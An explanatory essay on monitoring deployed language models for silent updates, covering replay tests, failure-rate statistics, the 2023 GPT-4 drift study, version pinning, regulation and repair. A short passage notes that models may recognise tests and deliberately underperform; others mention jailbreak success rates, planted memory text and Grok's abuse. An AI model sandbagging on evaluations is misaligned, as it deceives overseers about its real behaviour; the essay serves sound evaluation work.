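Suppose a travel company wants to know whether its customer service bot has started to invent refund rules. An engineer writes 1,000 customer questions and keeps them unchanged. She records the model's version and holds constant everything else that affects a reply, such as the temperature, the standing instructions and the documents the bot can search. She sends each question from a fresh account, so that saved memory can't affect the replies, and scores them by a written rule. If another model does the scoring, she has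 to keep its version the same too. Three months later she repeats the whole test.

Say the bot invents a rule in 10 replies the first time and in 30 the second. The rates are 1% and 3%, or 2% for both runs together. If nothing had changed, the two rates would typically differ by about

√(0.02 × 0.98 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0063

The actual difference, 0.02, is about 3.2 times the standard error (z ≈ 3.2). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about once in 700 comparisons. A rise from 10 to 15 would give a z of only 1.0, so a test of this size could easily miss a 50% increase. The calculation assumes 1,000 independent replies, so asking 100 questions ten times each would give the engineer less information.

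Frequent testing brings false alarms. With a threshold of z = 3.2, running this comparison every hour on a bot that never changed would produce about 12 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that replays a fixed set of prompts and adds up the evidence with e-values, a kind of statistic that stays valid however often the tester checks the results.

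Totals can also hide changes. The bot might fail on 10 questions in both runs, but on different ones. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, therefore compares versions request by request:

D = P[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g(x) is the type of outcome a version chooses for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the customer to a person. The engineer can use a D above zero to find which requests to look at, though the new outcome may be better. D doesn't detect cases where the bot answers both times but gets the refund rule wrong only the second time, so she still has to check the answers.

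### From a changed result to its cause

If the replay results stay the same while complaints rise, the engineer should suspect the inputs. She can send recent messages that got bad replies to the version she tested in the spring. If that version does equally badly on them, the customers' messages have changed and the bot probably hasn't. Running both old and new messages through both versions gives her all the failure rates she needs to split the rise using the earlier formula.

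If the replay results change, she can check the weights first, because the version name may show that they are different. Someone who runs an open model can compare the weights file with a saved copy. If the weights are the same, she can check stored state next. She can restore the old instructions, restore the old documents and clear the memory, one at a time, to see whether the old results return. She can leave the serving software for last because she probably can't inspect it, though she may be able to try the same model on another company's servers. That test could have exposed two of Anthropic's three faults.

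Sometimes two changes cause a fault together. If new training made Grok more willing to post abuse and the return of old instructions then prompted it, either restoring the earlier weights or removing those instructions might have stopped the abuse. An engineer who reversed only one change would blame that change for the whole problem.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller replay test. The researchers sent the model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to its most likely first tokens. Those probabilities vary between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages. On small open models, they could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for the two other methods they tried.

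They then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, so nobody has confirmed what happened.

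This method is most useful as an inexpensive way to decide when to run the full set of questions. It can't distinguish new weights from new serving software, and a shift in what follows "x" doesn't show that the model has become less safe or less accurate.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would give. The share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the prime number questions, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

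Chen and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers vary without an update. They gave the same opinion survey twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5, and 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed.

In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the conclusion many readers drew from the study. They distinguished a model's capabilities from its behaviour. Capabilities come from months of expensive training that the developer doesn't repeat, while the developer regularly shapes behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning. A model may therefore still be able to do something that it no longer does in response to the old prompt.

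The programming result supports them. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which look neat on a website but stop the program from running. In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the code was otherwise correct. When they later removed the extra text, June's programs passed 70% of the time and March's 52%. GPT-4 had improved at these problems, but its June output would still have broken any application that ran it directly.

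The result for prime numbers is more complicated. Chen and colleagues first tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost everything prime, while the June version called almost everything composite. They concluded that neither could do the task. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites and still found a drop in accuracy of 33 percentage points.

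Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 95% of composites in that range have such a factor. A model that recognizes only even numbers and multiples of five as composite, and labels everything else prime, would do well on the random set and very badly on the other. So the March version could probably tell primes from composites to some extent, but less well than one would infer from its 84% score.

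Most of the March version's lead over the June version also depended on working through the problem in steps. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. When the prompt did ask for them, the March version wrote several hundred characters on average and the June version about four. The June version had largely stopped following the instruction, which is a change in behaviour, but nobody showed that a different prompt would have restored the March result.

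James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Willison doubted the decline and thought people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. But he complained in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced* that OpenAI published no proper release notes, so developers were building on something that changed "in completely undocumented and mysterious ways".

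The study compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different, so it is good evidence that an update can change behaviour a lot. It gives no evidence that a version changes after its release.

### What pinning a version offers now

In 2023 OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months. Application developers can now often pin a version by requesting a specific dated model instead of whichever one the company currently recommends. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, contains what appears to be the company's promise about pinned models: "we won’t make changes that impact the outputs". Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI, which is consistent with that promise.

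Other model names are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it on 7 October 2026. If a replay test on that name gives different results over time, the differences mostly reflect OpenAI's releases of new models.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed what nine developers tell the public. All nine offer versioned names, and five have documented versions that customers can pin. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the system answering them is the one described in the safety report. Seven also run a public chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated version it uses. One rater scored the developers, although a co-author checked the evidence.

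A pinned name may also cover only part of the system. Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a safety filter as a silent update even if the weights stay the same. They found one better arrangement at Replicate, which hosts other developers' models. It identifies each version by a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents, so a tester who recorded the hash can later check that she is getting an identical copy.

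Pinning gives customers time to test an update before they adopt it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes treating a new model like any other software update, with automatic checks that block it until it passes. But the old version won't stay available forever, and it keeps its old faults. Chen and colleagues tried a well-known jailbreak on GPT-4 and found that the March version answered 78% of the harmful questions and the June version 31%. A company that stayed on the March version to keep its code running would also have kept the weaker defence against that jailbreak.

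### When a stable result misleads

Test questions can leak into training data, and the next version may then do well on the test without doing any better for customers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed this problem, called contamination, among the hard problems in evaluating language models. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid it by using the 50 newest easy problems on a programming website. *RADE* recommends testing every update on a fresh set of questions as well as the fixed set. The tester should give the fresh set to both versions, or she won't know whether a different score comes from the questions or the model.

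Some models can also recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, as Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model behaves differently when tested, consistent results from replaying the test show only that its behaviour under test is stable.

The company serving the model could also cheat. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest provider that sends some requests to a different model, and recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic. A company could easily recognise the prompt "x" sent every hour. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

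Outsiders can learn more about an open model because they can run the published weights themselves. They can then use methods such as the one in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) to compare a sample of replies from their own copy with a sample from the company's service. For a closed model, they have only the replies and what the company tells them.

### What 3,000 clean trials are worth

Suppose the travel bot answers 3,000 questions without inventing a single refund rule. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^3,000. That chance falls to 5% when

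p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

So the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. If it were any higher, a clean run of this length would happen less than one time in 20. She can estimate this bound by dividing three by the number of clean trials. Kaur, who credits the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives 299 trials for a failure rate of 1%. A bound of one in a million would take three million clean trials.

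One failure in the 3,000 questions would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and a good bot can easily fail one. With a true failure rate of 0.05%, half of what the engineer is trying to rule out, it would answer all 3,000 without a failure only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore chooses the number of test cases to limit both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one.

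A clean result on a small test may be weak evidence about rare failures. In Kaur's example of 520 prompts, a model that fails once in 1,000 tries would pass them all 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 2,000 would do so 77% of the time, so a pass barely helps to tell the two apart.

The formula doesn't include time, so a result stays valid for as long as the system and the way inputs are drawn stay the same. An update changes the system. Strictly, 3,000 trials of the old version don't establish a bound for the new one, although a replay test may show that little has changed. A product like Cursor, which can update four or five times a day, would need 12,000 to 15,000 trials a day to give each version the same bound. That is feasible when a program does the scoring but impractical when a person has to read every reply.

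The engineer drew her 3,000 questions from what customers normally ask. An attacker looks for a question that customers never ask, which breaks the second condition even though the system hasn't changed.

### Can a good record count against attackers?

Engineers trust fixed systems based on their record in some dangerous settings. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) discusses a method used for certain nuclear applications. Testers draw random cases from the "operational profile", the mix of demands the system will face in service, and a long run without failures supports an estimate of how often the system will fail when needed. The paper adds that an analyst must be able to defend the assumptions behind the statistics, and it gives an example in which the analyst can't do so at first.

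Records from real use can also count as evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts logs and monitoring reports, provided they are recent, authentic and traceable to a particular version. By that standard, if a chatbot's version changed every month, a year without incidents is mostly evidence about versions no longer in use.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposing view. Testers can miss a serious fault, and people will actively try to break an AI system's safety measures once it is in use. The paper calls for developers to make a positive case for safety, with quantified guarantees, before anyone places high confidence in a system. The nuclear analogy is weak here because most demands on a reactor's protection system come from physical faults, whereas someone attacking an AI system can try many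 variations until one gets through.

One reply is to include attackers in the record, which Kaur shows can be much more informative than a list of fixed prompts. Suppose a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). In the earlier comparison between failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts. If the team would also break the safe model 85% of the time, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a particular team. Attackers' tools also improve, so a failed attack in January is weaker evidence of how the model would hold up against attackers in December, even if the model hasn't changed.

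Another response is to build a statistical test that allows for adaptive attackers. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports such a procedure. In its main test, the procedure never gave false assurance, but it gave no assurance at all, even in the clean case, where the researchers had required it to give assurance at least 80% of the time.

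A fixed system's record seems to me good evidence about failures nobody is trying to cause, such as a misquoted refund rule, as long as somebody checks that customers' questions haven't changed. It is weak evidence about failures that people want to cause, such as Tay's abusive tweets. A thousand days without trouble would have been almost no evidence of what would happen after someone posted the echo command on 4chan. Freezing the system still helps, because an attacker who finds a fault in it doesn't change the replies other people get. If a system learns from everyone, an attack can change those replies too, so the developer's earlier tests of ordinary questions may no longer be valid.

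### Repairing a learner and repairing a fixed model

The right repair depends on where the fault is.

| What happened | Repair | Whom it helps | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training made the weights worse | Restore the earlier weights | Everyone who uses the model | Memories saved in the meantime, and bad data that could go into the next version |
| Someone planted text in a store or memory | Delete the text | Everyone who shares the store, or one user | Copies, and entries nobody has found |
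| Someone found an input that makes a fixed model fail | Filter the input | Anyone exposed to attacks the filter recognises | The fault itself, which a reworded input may still reach |
| Someone found an input that makes a fixed model fail | Retrain the model | Potentially everyone, including against related attacks | Other faults, and possibly new ones |

Restoring earlier weights is the simplest fix if the developer kept a good copy, but it undoes any improvements from the update. It doesn't help when someone has found a fault by probing a model with frozen weights, because the earlier copy has the same fault. Deleting text is quick once someone has found it.

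A filter is usually the faster repair for a fixed model. It doesn't change the weights, so earlier tests of the model alone remain valid, but the developer has to retest the whole product because the filter may block harmless messages. Retraining can fix more of the problem, but its results are less predictable. The June 2023 updates cut the jailbreak's success rate on GPT-4 by more than half, but on GPT-3.5 only from 100% to 96%. GPT-4's update also cut the share of opinion questions it answered from 97.6% to 22.1%. Some people may have welcomed that change, but anyone who used GPT-4 for surveys would have had to start again.

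Microsoft would have faced the same choice with Tay. If the bot had only echoed users, removing one command would have stopped the echoes. If it had stored the trolls' phrases, engineers would also have had to find and delete them. If it had updated its weights, they would have needed to restore a copy of the weights from that morning.

### How regulators draw the line

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, drew the distinction in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The paper defines a "locked" algorithm as one that always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. An "adaptive" algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may give different outputs before and after an update.

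Until then the agency had typically cleared only locked algorithms. Zagoudis (2019) gives two examples: IDx-DR, which detects an eye disease caused by diabetes, and a Viz.AI product that looks for signs of stroke in CT scans. Only the manufacturer could modify these algorithms, and it had to verify the result.

The definition fits a program that classifies scans better than it fits a chatbot. A language model with frozen weights and no memory doesn't change with use, but it can give different answers to the same question, so it meets only half of the definition. A replay test for such a model has to compare how often it gives each answer.

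For algorithms that do change, the discussion paper suggested that manufacturers set performance goals and a procedure for changes in advance. The Digital Medicine Society's *Artificial intelligence in software as a medical device* describes the FDA's proposed version of this, a "Predetermined Change Control Plan" that the manufacturer submits before the device goes on sale, listing the modifications it expects to make. The regulator can then judge a range of future versions, and the method for checking them, before the updates are made.

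The EU's AI Act covers both fixed and learning systems because its definition of an AI system, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*, includes machines that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but doesn't require them to adapt. Article 15, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds a duty for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

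The same article separately requires security, whether or not the system learns. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists attacks on both learning and fixed models, including data and model poisoning and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* gives systems that continue to "learn" as one reason.

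However, feedback loops can occur when a model's weights are frozen. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes them as a model's outputs influencing the data it later receives. This happened with Grok when its replies became part of the thread it read next. The sentence on feedback loops doesn't specify whether a system with frozen weights "continues to learn" if it saves notes or reads its own old posts.

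Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules focus on the model, while many changes happen in the software around it. They propose requiring companies to disclose, within a fixed period, any change to standing instructions, filters, search, tools or the routing of requests. Companies would also have to update their documentation after a large enough change in measured behaviour, and run new safety tests after a large enough change in capabilities or refusals. The proposed thresholds are only illustrative. Under such a rule, xAI would have had to report the update that added Grok's old instructions, but a deadline of more than 16 hours would have passed only after the bot was offline.
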